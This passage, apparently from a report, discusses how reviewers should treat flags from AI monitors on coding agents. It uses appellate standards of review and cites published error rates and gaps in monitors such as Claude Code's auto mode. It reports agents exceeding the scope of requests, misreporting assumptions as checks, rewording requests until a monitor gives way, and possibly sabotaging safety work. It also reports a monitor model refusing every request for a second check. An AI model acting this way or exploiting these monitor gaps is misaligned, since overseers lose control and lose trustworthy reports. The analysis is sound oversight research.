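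The accuracy figure is the riskiest part of the display because a developer who reads that only six of 40 such flags were correct may dismiss this one, even though a 15 percent chance of destroying live data can easily justify stopping. Leaving the figure out would be worse, since the developer would have to guess it from a few remembered cases. Placing it after the consequence and the link to the table should help, because people in the alarm experiments ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them.

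No option is selected in advance, and the command does not run until the developer picks one. The log records both the developer's first opinion and their final choice, so the organisation can see whether the flag changed the developer's mind. This record may also matter if people later dispute who was responsible.

Nobody has tested this display as a whole, and parts that work separately may be too much to read together. At 33 seconds per decision, the time taken with the fullest screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewing the 118 flags in the worked example would take a little over an hour, about twice as long as with a short description. Reviewing all 10,000 actions this way would take more than 90 hours, and few people would keep reading the screen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, cites a report that Claude Code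 users approve 93 percent of the prompts they see. It also found that practitioners look more closely at requests that seem risky or unexpected. That attention is easier to sustain if the full display appears rarely.

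## What appellate courts teach about overturning a first decision

Even with all the relevant facts, a reviewer needs to know how wrong a decision must be to justify overturning it. An appeals court identifies the kind of question the trial judge answered, then applies a *standard of review*, a rule about how much weight that answer deserves. It does not retry the case or simply ask whether its own judges would have decided differently.

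### Four standards

American appeals courts decide questions of law afresh. In a 1991 case cited in *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011), the Supreme Court said that "no form of appellate deference is acceptable" on such questions. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1948), for example, the manufacturers of gypsum board had all taken patent licences from one company, which set their prices. The trial court thought an earlier ruling on General Electric's patents allowed this. The Supreme Court held that it did not, without asking whether the trial court's reading had been reasonable.

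Findings of fact get much more protection. An appeals court may set aside a trial judge's finding only for *clear error*, which under *Gypsum* means that the court has a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. In that case, the trial court had found that the manufacturers had no common plan. The government relied mainly on documents from the time and called many of the people who had written them as witnesses. Most denied under cross-examination that they had acted together, but the documents suggested otherwise. The Supreme Court gave the denials little weight and rejected the finding.

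In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), by contrast, the Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision. A city in North Carolina had hired a 24-year-old man with a new degree in physical education as its recreation director over a 39-year-old schoolteacher with wider experience, including running recreation at a hospital. The trial judge found that she was better qualified and that the city had rejected her because she was a woman. The appeals court read the same record, decided that the job was mainly about athletics and concluded that the man was better qualified. According to the opinion, which is available on FindLaw, the Supreme Court found both readings plausible and would have let either stand if a trial judge had chosen it, so it ruled for the teacher.

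A third standard, *abuse of discretion*, covers decisions with a range of acceptable answers, such as whether to postpone a hearing or how long a prison sentence should be. An appeals court cannot replace a five-year sentence just because it would have chosen four.

Finally, an appeals court can find a mistake and still uphold the result if the mistake was a *harmless error*. In *Chapman v. California* (1967), a prosecutor had told the jury to treat the defendants' silence as a sign of guilt, which the Constitution forbids. The Supreme Court ruled that a court can uphold a conviction despite such an error only if the prosecution proves beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. The prosecution could not prove this, so the Court reversed the convictions.

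### Why appeals courts defer

Part of the explanation is that the trial judge saw the witnesses. In *Anderson*, the only woman on the hiring committee testified that nobody had asked the male applicants how their wives felt about the job, then remembered commenting on it to the man who was hired. The trial judge took the comment as a joke. No one could tell from the transcript whether that was right, but her tone of voice might have made it clear.

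The Court also reasoned that trial judges become good at deciding questions of fact because they do it all the time. It added that going through all the evidence again would take appeals judges a great deal of time and probably add little accuracy. It would also force the parties to persuade three more judges after they had put their efforts into persuading one.

The Court said that the clear error standard also applies to findings based only on documents, even though an appeals judge can read a contract as well as a trial judge can. Access to evidence is therefore not the only reason for deference. Justice Blackmun refused to endorse this part of the opinion because the case did not require the Court to decide it. Justice Powell worried that overburdened appeals courts would treat the ruling as permission to skip a thorough reading of the record. Zobrosky argues that the clear error standard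 is inadequate for constitutional cases.

### What reversal rates show

Federal appeals courts reversed 7.9 percent of the appeals they decided in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts. The rate was 11.5 percent in most civil cases between private parties and 7.5 percent in criminal cases. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., raised the criminal rate by reversing in 153 of 176 cases, and the rate for the rest of the country was about 5.4 percent.

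The 7.9 percent is also low partly because of how the courts count. They record a partial reversal as an affirmance, and the total includes dismissed appeals and 2,226 decisions on whether prisoners could appeal. Of the appeals that ended in an affirmance, a reversal or a remand (an order sending the case back), about 12 percent were reversals or remands.

Low reversal rates might mean that trial judges are usually right, that appeals courts defer too much, or that people bring many weak appeals. Rates can be much higher in courts that choose their own cases. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 47 of the 63 decisions it either affirmed or reversed in its 2024–25 term, or 74.6 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 Present)*. The Texas Supreme Court reversed in 72.3 percent of the cases it heard that term, as Ho, Kiernan and Frappier (2025) report. These rates don't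 measure how often the courts below are wrong, because the cases are not a representative sample of their decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court decides only about 68 argued cases a term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), and it has little reason to spend that time on decisions that look obviously right.

Suppose trial judges get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the losing side appeals in 40 of those cases and in 360 of the correctly decided ones. An appeals court that made no mistakes would reverse 10 percent of the decisions it reviewed. If appeals became more expensive and people brought only 60 of the 360 appeals of correct decisions, the same court would reverse 40 percent, even though the trial judges were no worse than before. *Beware of Numbers* (2002) makes a related objection to statistical studies of bias in appeals courts: the official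 database contains very little about what the parties argued.

An experiment can get around this problem. Edwards (2019), in *Why Appeals Courts Rarely Reverse Lower Courts*, had law and political science students decide appeals and randomly varied which side had won in the lower court. A side was more likely to win the appeal if it had won in the lower court. Appeals courts affirm roughly 90 percent of decisions, and Edwards estimates that this bias may raise that share by as much as 7 percent. Even if it does, about five in six appeals would still fail without the bias, but the courts would be wrongly rejecting up to four in ten of the appeals that ought to succeed. The participants were students, so the effect on judges could be smaller.

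Huang found evidence of extra deference among real judges. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government sped up deportation cases, and tens of thousands of immigration appeals reached two federal appeals courts, raising their caseloads by more than 40 percent. Both courts then reversed less often in civil cases, which had nothing to do with immigration, while the rate in the other courts stayed fairly flat. Reversals at one of the two had also fallen in the late 1990s, when five of its 13 judgeships were vacant, and recovered once most of the seats were filled.

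Conversely, *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* (Howell, 2026) tested whether adding judges led to more reversals in 24 state courts. It found no statistically significant effect, but only four courts had expanded by four or more judges at once, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an important effect. Howell could reproduce Huang's result with Huang's data but not with a different database.

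Turan assumed in a simulation that a reviewer becomes less reliable as cases pile up. Huang's results suggest that overloaded judges tend to uphold the first decision. An organisation can check for the same effect by comparing how its reviewers treat similar flags on busy and quiet days.

An organization should not expect a written standard to produce consistent decisions by itself. *Judicial Specialization and Deference in Asylum Cases on the US Courts* (2023) cites a finding that asylum seekers in 2004–2005 were 19 times as likely to win a remand in one federal appeals court as in another. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2025) examined more than 400,000 cases and found that the political alignment between appeals judges and trial judges increasingly influences reversals. Earlier research discussed in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux?* (Eisenberg and Heise, 2015) found that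 appeals courts overturn jury verdicts more often than judges' decisions, even though the law gives juries' findings stronger protection. Differences between the cases may explain some of this.

### Sending a decision back

An appeals court that sends a case back also tells the first decision-maker what went wrong. In *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982), a discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that when an appeals court sets aside a finding because it rests on a legal mistake, it should normally let the trial court find the facts again instead of doing so itself. In *Gypsum*, the Supreme Court rejected the trial court's main findings and left it to reconsider others in light of the opinion.

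A remand leaves the final result open. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, which examines how federal courts review disability benefits decisions, cites a 2007 government finding that 66 percent of claimants who won a remand eventually received benefits. About a third therefore went through the process again and still did not receive them.

Remands can also improve later decisions if someone studies them. In one hearing office with few remands, the judges who decide benefit claims circulated summaries of court rulings twice a year. Judges in a district with many remands complained that the courts did not understand their work, and the judges' offices had no organised way to learn from the rulings. These accounts come from interviews and don't show whether the summaries kept remands low.

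Preventing mistakes may be a better use of money than correcting them. In 2015, the benefits agency paid $38 million in legal fees to claimants who had won in court. The same money would have paid for about 240 more hearing judges, an 18 percent increase. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* calculates that hiring them would probably have prevented more errors than the courts corrected. Likewise, a company whose monitor raises many correct flags might do better to narrow its agent's permissions than to hire more reviewers.

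A monitor or reviewer can remand a command too. If the agent proposes deleting `customers_copy`, the monitor could reply, "You have not shown that this is test data. Find out which programs have read the table in the past month, then propose again." A bare refusal might only lead the agent to look for another way to delete the table. The agent should have to return with new evidence, and the organisation should limit the number of attempts. Otherwise the agent could keep rewording its case until the monitor accepted it.

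### From standards of review to rules for flags

Appellate courts defer most when the first decision-maker had evidence they lack, and least when they can answer the question just as well themselves. An organisation can use the same principle to decide how much weight to give a monitor's flag. The table suggests a starting point for each kind of question a monitor might try to answer.

| Question for the monitor | Closest legal comparison | What the flag should do |
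|---|---|---|
| Does the command break a clear written rule, judging by a full log? | Question of law | Block |
| Is the agent's factual claim true? | Clear error | Block if the log contradicts the claim; otherwise ask the agent for evidence |
| Did the agent choose the best of several permitted methods? | Abuse of discretion | Stay suppressed unless the choice is plainly unreasonable |
| Did a minor breach of procedure make any difference? | Harmless error | Stay in the log if the breach clearly did no harm |
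| What did the developer mean? | Testimony that the appeals court did not hear | Go to the developer as a question |

The organisation still has to weigh the disruption from a needless stop against the seriousness of a missed harm. A monitor might correctly flag a breach of a rule that is too trivial to justify halting a long job.

Suppose the company forbids agents from deleting any table that has changed since its last backup. The log shows that the last backup of `customers_copy` was on Sunday and that someone added rows on Tuesday. The monitor has the rule and all the facts needed to apply it, so it can block the deletion even though the agent believes the table is test data.

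Without that rule, the monitor might have to judge whether "clean up the test data" covers this table. It has only a few words from the developer as evidence of what they meant, so it should ask. A written rule against deleting "important data" would not help much, because the monitor would still have to guess what the company considers important.

The agent might also claim that no program uses the table, when the log shows that `billing_export` read it yesterday. This resembles the conflict in *Gypsum* between the witnesses' denials and the documents written at the time. The monitor can block the command until the agent explains the discrepancy. If the log had no record either way, the monitor would have less reason to reject the claim, but it could still ask the agent to check.

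A command that deletes something permanently should wait for the developer's answer, even when that answer deserves deference. Courts can suspend a judgment during an appeal for the same reason, and they consider whether the losing side would otherwise suffer irreversible harm.

### Where the comparison fails

Appeals courts see only the cases that a losing party brings to them. People who are refused disability benefits can appeal, but the government cannot appeal when a hearing judge awards them. Court judges therefore see few of the claims that hearing judges grant, and a claim that seems strong to them may look weak to someone who has dealt with hundreds of others. A reviewer who sees only flagged commands has a similarly narrow view, while a monitor that reads every command covers a broader range. An organisation can broaden the reviewer's view by adding some ordinary commands to the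 queue.

Hubert uses a mathematical model to show that relying on the losing side to find errors and appeal can also allow unbiased trial judges to put less effort into deciding correctly. Developers might likewise give vaguer instructions if they expect a monitor to catch misunderstandings, though that is only a guess.

Appeals courts also presume that the trial judge acted honestly and actually made the decision. In *Anderson*, the trial judge announced the result and then asked the winning side to draft the findings, so the appeals court scrutinised them more closely. The Supreme Court has criticised judges who copy such drafts word for word, but it accepted these findings because the judge had set out the main points first, let the losing side object and changed the draft considerably.

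An AI agent has not earned that presumption. It may report an assumption as something it checked, so the monitor should compare the agent's claims with the log wherever possible. A developer's approval also deserves little deference if the developer accepted the agent's explanation without opening the table. An organisation can reserve the stronger protection of the clear error standard for reviewers who have looked at the evidence and recorded their own reason.

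Judges usually have to explain their decisions. According to U.S. Courts, federal appeals courts gave reasons in about 95 percent of their decisions in the year to September 2025, although 86 percent of the decisions were unpublished, which generally means that they do not bind later courts. Written reasons let the losing party and higher courts look for mistakes. A monitor's flag that consists only of a score gives the reviewer no reasoning to check. A language model can add a plausible reason, but that reason may have little to do with how it reached its verdict. A reason is more useful if it cites a specific rule and a specific line of the log, because the reviewer can check both.

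The courts' concern about the effort of repeating work applies less to monitors, because a second reading by a machine usually takes much less time and effort than one by three judges. A monitor therefore has less reason to accept an agent's plausible finding just to avoid redoing the work. Human review still takes a lot of time, so there is a good case for not reopening a developer's careful decision without new evidence.

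An appeals court often has less evidence than the trial judge, and a person reviewing a monitor's flag may likewise have less than the monitor. A monitor with the full log could have a record that a program read `customers_copy` yesterday, while the developer sees only one line of command text. The developer should defer to the log on that fact. Claude Code's monitor has less evidence than the developer, because its designers withhold the results of the agent's searches. If the developer has opened the table and found only invented names, that is better evidence of its contents than the monitor's inference from the command.

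## Monitors now used on AI agents

AI companies have published far more about monitors that can block a coding agent's commands than about those that read transcripts afterwards.

### Reading transcripts afterwards

AI companies let their own agents work on safety research and model training. GovAI explains that the companies worry that a misaligned agent, one with aims its developers did not intend, could use this access to sabotage work on AI risks. Such sabotage might not cause a failure that a colleague would notice, so someone has to look for it.

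A monitor's sensitivity is only one factor in whether a company responds to an attack. Suppose a company monitors 80 percent of its agents' transcripts and the monitor flags 90 percent of the attacks in them. Later filters keep 70 percent of those, and reviewers escalate 80 percent of the attacks they see. The company then responds to about 40 percent of attacks (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8). If it published only the monitor's sensitivity, outsiders would see a figure of 90 percent.

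GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about this kind of monitoring. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which corresponds to the 90 percent in the example. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. But if employees notice only blatant misbehaviour, a monitor could flag everything they flag and still miss all the subtle cases.

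GovAI asks companies to publish the missing factors: the share of output they monitor for each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a reviewer, and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. It also asks them to publish the delay before detection and to use synthetic attacks that resemble real ones. A company could measure the escalation rate by slipping synthetic transcripts into the ordinary review queue. This would also show whether reviewers become careless when nearly everything they read is harmless.

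Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists monitoring coverage by type of traffic, according to ai.rud.is (2026). One monitor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reads all extended-reasoning output from agents in common setups, while sampling rates for other traffic vary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has extended transcript monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them, and it is developing controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

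Another type of monitor reads a model's internal activity, the numbers a neural network computes while producing an answer. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that the company already runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating this activity into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That is mainly a reason not to rely on the absence of a flag, and a flag may still be worth investigating.

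### When Claude Code's monitor blocks a command

In *auto mode*, Claude Code's monitor approves or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the developer's approval. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026.

The monitor still does not receive the results of the agent's searches, but it now receives more than the user's messages and the agent's commands. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it also receives the project's instruction file, where a team can write its own rules. Before a command that would discard changes not yet saved in version control, Claude Code checks whether any such changes exist and sends the result to the monitor. Before a code upload, the monitor is also told whether the destination is public.

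The default rules cover the deletion of `customers_copy`. They block the agent from deleting a resource that holds data if the agent did not create it in the session and the user did not name it. "Clean up the test data" does not name the table, so a monitor that applies the rule correctly will block the command. The refusal usually gives the agent only the name of the rule.

The developer can overrule this block with a message that names both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, which here is the particular table. "You can delete tables" would probably not be enough. An approval covers only one action unless the developer makes it a standing one. These requirements address the monitor's most common type of miss, which is treating a vague remark as consent.

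Anthropic divides the monitor's rules into soft rules, which an explicit request can override, and hard rules, which it cannot. The built-in hard rule forbids data exfiltration, and an organisation can add others. Separately from the monitor, Claude Code never automatically approves deleting certain critical folders, such as the user's entire home folder, even after a specific request.

After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the developer gets ordinary approval prompts. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Users cannot change either limit. At a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to get twenty false blocks, so ordinary false positives probably don't explain why a session reaches a limit. Anthropic originally described the limits as protection against an agent that keeps pushing towards something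 the user would not want. It now says in its documentation that repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks information about the systems at the developer's company. The developer has to work out which explanation applies.

Anthropic's original design ended a run that reached a limit when nobody was there to answer. The current version blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. This saves more of the work if the blocks were mistaken, but gives an overeager agent more chances to do damage.

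### How often the monitor is wrong

Outside researchers have tested Claude Code's monitor on harder cases than Anthropic did. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave three coding agents requests that deliberately left out some of the limits on what the agents could touch. One request asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying to delete only the user's own. An agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and its monitor allowed it.

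The table gives the published error rates for Claude Code's monitor and the number of actions in each test.

| Test | Date | Bad actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: employees' everyday actions | March 2026 | – | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic: real overeager actions | March 2026 | 17% of 52 | – |
| Anthropic: invented data exfiltration | March 2026 | 5.7% of 1,000 | – |
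| Anthropic: dangerous commands planted in prompts | August 2026 | 11% of 1,053 | – |
| Yang and colleagues: ambiguous requests | November 2026 | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |

The 17 percent is only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The March tests also used a monitor running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now Sonnet 5.

In the test by Yang and colleagues, the monitor blocked 46 percent of the out-of-scope actions and 37 percent of the permitted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its verdicts also changed when the researchers resubmitted the same actions. It missed 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions the first time, and 10 and 16 in the two repeat runs.

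The monitors often lacked the information needed to classify an action correctly. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions by the three agents, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of the agent's earlier commands. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the number of out-of-scope actions that Claude Code's monitor missed fell from 16 to 2 out of 24, and the share of permitted actions it wrongly blocked fell from 42 percent to 2 percent. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with that sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

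An organisation may therefore gain more from clearer instructions than from a better monitor. But real users would probably gain less than in the test, because Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key. A developer who writes "clean up the test data" may not realise there is a limit to mention.

The same study helps explain why more information doesn't always improve a monitor's judgments. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the actions using the same procedure. With the original requests, adding the results of the agent's earlier commands changed the average miss rate from 58 to 62 percent. When the requests stated the limits, adding those results cut it from 9 to 2 percent. A result showing that a file belongs to a colleague, for example, is useful only if the monitor has also been told that colleagues' files are off limits.

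A monitor that detects a breach may still approve it. The monitor for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rates an action's authorisation and its risk separately. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. In nearly all 16 cases, its stated reasons included that the action was reversible or small in scale. Approval might be sensible for a trivial breach, but an organisation that wants its limits enforced has to make clear that low risk does not justify exceeding them.

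A monitor's miss rate can also be low because the monitor fails to answer. When the researchers replaced the model behind Claude Code's monitor with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, it missed only 1 of the 24 out-of-scope actions instead of 10. But Opus 5.5 had refused all 197 requests for a second, more careful check, and Claude Code blocks an action when its monitor gives no verdict. In another test, the number of permitted actions it wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

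### Judging what a command does

A command's text may not reveal its effects, as the earlier example of `python3 setup.py` showed. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

The researchers ran Claude Code's auto mode on these tasks with models from other companies, so the results reflect its design more than the performance of Anthropic's own monitor. The harm occurred in 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6 percent when an agent ran without a monitor. They then tested Caper, which runs each command in an isolated workspace, gives a monitor a short report of what changed, and restores the earlier state if the monitor flags a problem. Inside Claude Code, Caper reduced the harm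 to 6.9 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 2 percent of their harmless counterparts. In the researchers' own setup, the same kind of monitor without the report blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless counterparts.

Caper lets a monitor judge an action after it happens, while it can still be undone. Caper's isolation adds only about half a second to an allowed command, but Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the workspace, such as an email or a change to a remote database. If `customers_copy` were on the company's live server, the agent would first need to work on a copy of the database.

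### Blocking compared with human approval

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is the most direct comparison between a blocking monitor and people approving commands. Overall, the monitor blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands and the testers refused 13.6 percent. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's block rate stayed flat. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6 percent, barely more than the monitor alone.

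The testers had no project of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than a developer protecting a live database, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it did not, some of the decline could reflect differences between the people who had short sessions and those who had long ones.

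Evidence from ordinary use also suggests that many developers approve actions without much thought. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not in itself a mistake. Rejecting a plan can also mean asking for changes, so the 39 percent does not measure how often people notice danger. Still, users may read plans more closely because plans describe the purpose of the work and appear less often than prompts.

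*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This suggests that an organisation can't assume a careful code reviewer will also read approval prompts carefully, though some of those actions may have been safe to approve quickly.

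Many people also avoid the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of mishandled files, and 80 of them involved actions that ran without anyone being asked. Without a blocking monitor, these users would realistically have no review at all.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these flagged sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, perhaps depending on the task, and a model graded the harm. The manual sessions may also have included commands that nobody saw, because almost half of active command-line users had created rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

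None of this shows whether a blocking flag is better than an advisory one, because the testers saw no flags. The experiment compares blocking with unaided approval. People might do far better if they saw only the few commands that the monitor had flagged, along with its reasons. But where a miss is much worse than a needless stop, they would have to do very well to beat blocking. In the earlier example, the reviewer had to uphold more than about 91 percent of true flags. Anthropic could have tested advisory flags by adding a third group that saw them.

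*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article by Anthropic about its customers, describes a similar arrangement built by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. Zhou used a small model to approve routine actions, about 90 percent of the total, and send sensitive ones to a person over Slack. He dropped the project when auto mode became available.

At the software company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions included a block. The article presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful, but false blocks alone could produce the same figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10 percent chance of at least one false block.

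Some of these engineers return to manual review for production systems or for messages to other people, and Anthropic recommends it for high-stakes changes to production systems. That makes sense if they read a small number of commands carefully and know things about the system that the monitor does not. But switching to manual review replaces the monitor's check instead of adding to it. An organisation can also keep auto mode on and require the developer's approval for certain commands, but Claude Code applies that rule before it consults the monitor. The developer therefore judges the commands that the organisation considers most sensitive without a flag from the monitor.

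### Where the machine already prevails

A Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002, and aviation then had to settle whether pilots should obey a person or a machine when the two conflict. The planes had been approaching each other at the same height. Both carried a collision avoidance system, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The two systems coordinated their instructions, telling the passenger jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of this, told the passenger jet to descend. Its crew obeyed him, the cargo crew obeyed the system, and all 71 people on the two planes died.

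German investigators found that the rules on how to respond to the system were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization then clarified that pilots should follow the system even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This rule settles in advance whose instruction prevails, although the system's instruction is not strictly a blocking flag, because the pilots still have to carry it out.

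There were good reasons to choose the machine over the controller. With seconds left, the machine has more recent information, and a needless climb does very little harm compared with a collision. Its two instructions also work only if both crews follow them, so neither crew can be left to use its own judgement. Most flags on coding agents are different, because a deletion can usually wait and the developer may know more than the monitor. The two cases are more alike when an agent is about to do something irreversible and nobody is available to ask.

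Tennis shows how people's judgement can change when a machine can overrule them. From 2006, players at major tournaments could challenge a line call, and a ball-tracking camera system would decide. In *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), Almog, Gauriot and colleagues compared umpires' calls before and after this change. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall and wrongly called good balls out less often, but they let more out balls stand.

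The researchers attribute this to the psychological burden of being overruled by the machine, particularly after wrongly calling a ball out. That mistake is especially conspicuous because it can stop a rally that should have continued. Something similar could happen to a developer if colleagues complain about every needless stop but rarely hear about a bad approval. An organisation should measure both kinds of mistake after it introduces a monitor, since a fall in the total can hide a rise in the more harmful kind.

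Many tournaments have since replaced line judges with cameras that call every ball. In July 2025, during Wimbledon's first tournament without line judges, staff accidentally switched off the tracking on part of Centre Court for one game. A shot landed out, but the system didn't call it. Nobody had told the umpire that the tracking was off, and he had the players replay the point.

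## Who answers when monitor and monitored system conflict

If the agent deletes `customers_copy` and the table turns out to be live, each party can blame somebody else. The developer relied on the monitor, the monitor's maker had warned that it misses some dangerous actions, and the agent's maker can blame the developer's vague instruction. The organisation that chose the settings may not be held responsible, because nobody there saw the command.

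### Causal, legal and moral responsibility

*Causal* responsibility concerns whose act or omission led to the harm. *Legal* responsibility concerns who has to pay compensation or a penalty. *Moral* responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what a person knew and could have done.

Causation, liability and blame often fall on different parties. An AI agent whose command deletes a database table causes the loss, but it owns nothing and cannot pay for it. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product even if it took every reasonable care. A developer who approved the deletion after seeing only one line of command text helped cause the loss, but deserves less blame than one who opened the table, saw live orders and approved the deletion anyway.

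Four parties might have to answer for the loss. The table bases each party's responsibility on what that party controls. This is a judgement about fairness, not a statement of law.

| Party | What it controls | What it can fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The decision on a flag | Checking the evidence within reach in the time available |
| Deploying organisation | Permissions, thresholds, backups and the reviewer's workload | Rules that suit the possible harm, and a reviewer who is able to review |
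| Maker of the monitor | The model, its default rules and what information it receives | Error rates worse than users had reason to expect |
| Maker of the agent | How the agent acts on vague instructions and reports what it did | Actions beyond the request, and false accounts of them |

One party can have two of these roles. Anthropic makes both Claude Code's agent and its monitor, so it can't defend one by blaming the other. The developer who reviews the flag also wrote the instruction "clean up the test data", and might be at fault for that instruction even if the monitor had raised no flag.

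### How mock jurors assign blame

There is little evidence on how courts treat someone who overruled a correct flag, but researchers have asked members of the public to judge such cases. In a 2025 experiment described in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist sued over a missed brain bleed, and 682 read about one sued over a missed cancer. The researchers, from Brown University and other institutions, randomly varied what participants learned about an AI's reading of the same scan. The table shows the share who decided the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

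| What participants learned | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

People judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality significantly more culpable when an AI had correctly flagged it than when there was no AI, but an AI that also missed it made no significant difference. In the brain bleed case, learning that half of the AI's flags were false removed the extra blame. In the cancer case, the same information lowered the share of people who blamed the radiologist by less than six percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups of about 136 people.

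A flag with a PPV of 50 percent is still strong evidence of a brain bleed, so the PPV is a weak excuse for ignoring the flag. But the radiologist in the story had looked at the scan and might reasonably have judged the flag to be false. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* quotes lead author Michael Bernstein, who thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right and sympathize more with the radiologist once they learn that it doesn't.

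In a study published in March 2026, the same group tested whether the radiologist's procedure matters. According to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people each read one of two versions of the brain bleed case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. Nearly 75 percent found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist read it twice.

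In the second version, the radiologist looked at the scan twice and also formed an opinion without the AI. The study can't show which of these differences impressed people. If only the second look mattered, a hospital could get the same legal protection by having radiologists look again after a flag, without changing whether they see the scan or the AI's result first.

These experiments are a poor guide to what courts would do. A real jury hears expert witnesses argue about what a competent radiologist would have done, receives instructions from a judge and discusses the case before it decides. The participants read a short description and answered a question about duty of care, without having to decide whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved the patient or how much money to award. Most malpractice claims end in a settlement, which is one reason the researchers used invented cases.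 But lawyers negotiating a settlement have to guess how a jury would react, and radiologists may change their behaviour because of what they expect a jury to think.

### Why a reviewer may obey a flag they doubt

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State Health News that radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI because the disagreement will be used against them if they turn out to be wrong. Patients then face unnecessary tests and anxiety.

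If a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, as assumed earlier, the organisation's threshold for upholding a flag under the blocking rule is about a 2 percent chance of harm. A reviewer who will be blamed for a miss but loses nothing from a needless stop has a threshold of zero, so the safest course for that reviewer is to uphold every flag. The organisation then pays for human review and gets the same decisions as it would from automatic blocking.

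A developer can also have the opposite incentive. One with a deadline feels the full harm of a needless stop, but might expect to bear only a tenth of the harm from a lost table. The harms to the developer are then 1 and 5, which gives a threshold of about 17 percent. In the earlier example, about 15 percent of flags were correct, so this developer would overrule all 118 of them, including the 18 that were right.

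The mock jurors' verdicts would also give a reviewer little reason to look harder when the monitor is silent. They judged a radiologist no more harshly for missing something the AI had missed too, and less harshly if they knew that the AI seldom missed anything. A reviewer who worried only about blame would follow flags and check less carefully when there were none, as people already tend to do in experiments on automation bias.

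An organisation can reduce these distortions by judging reviewers on what they could have known at the time. A reviewer who opened the table, found only invented names and recorded this before overruling the flag made a good decision, even if the table later turns out to have been important. The organisation also needs to count needless stops as carefully as missed harms, since reviewers will otherwise protect themselves against whichever their manager notices.

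### What the EU's AI Act requires

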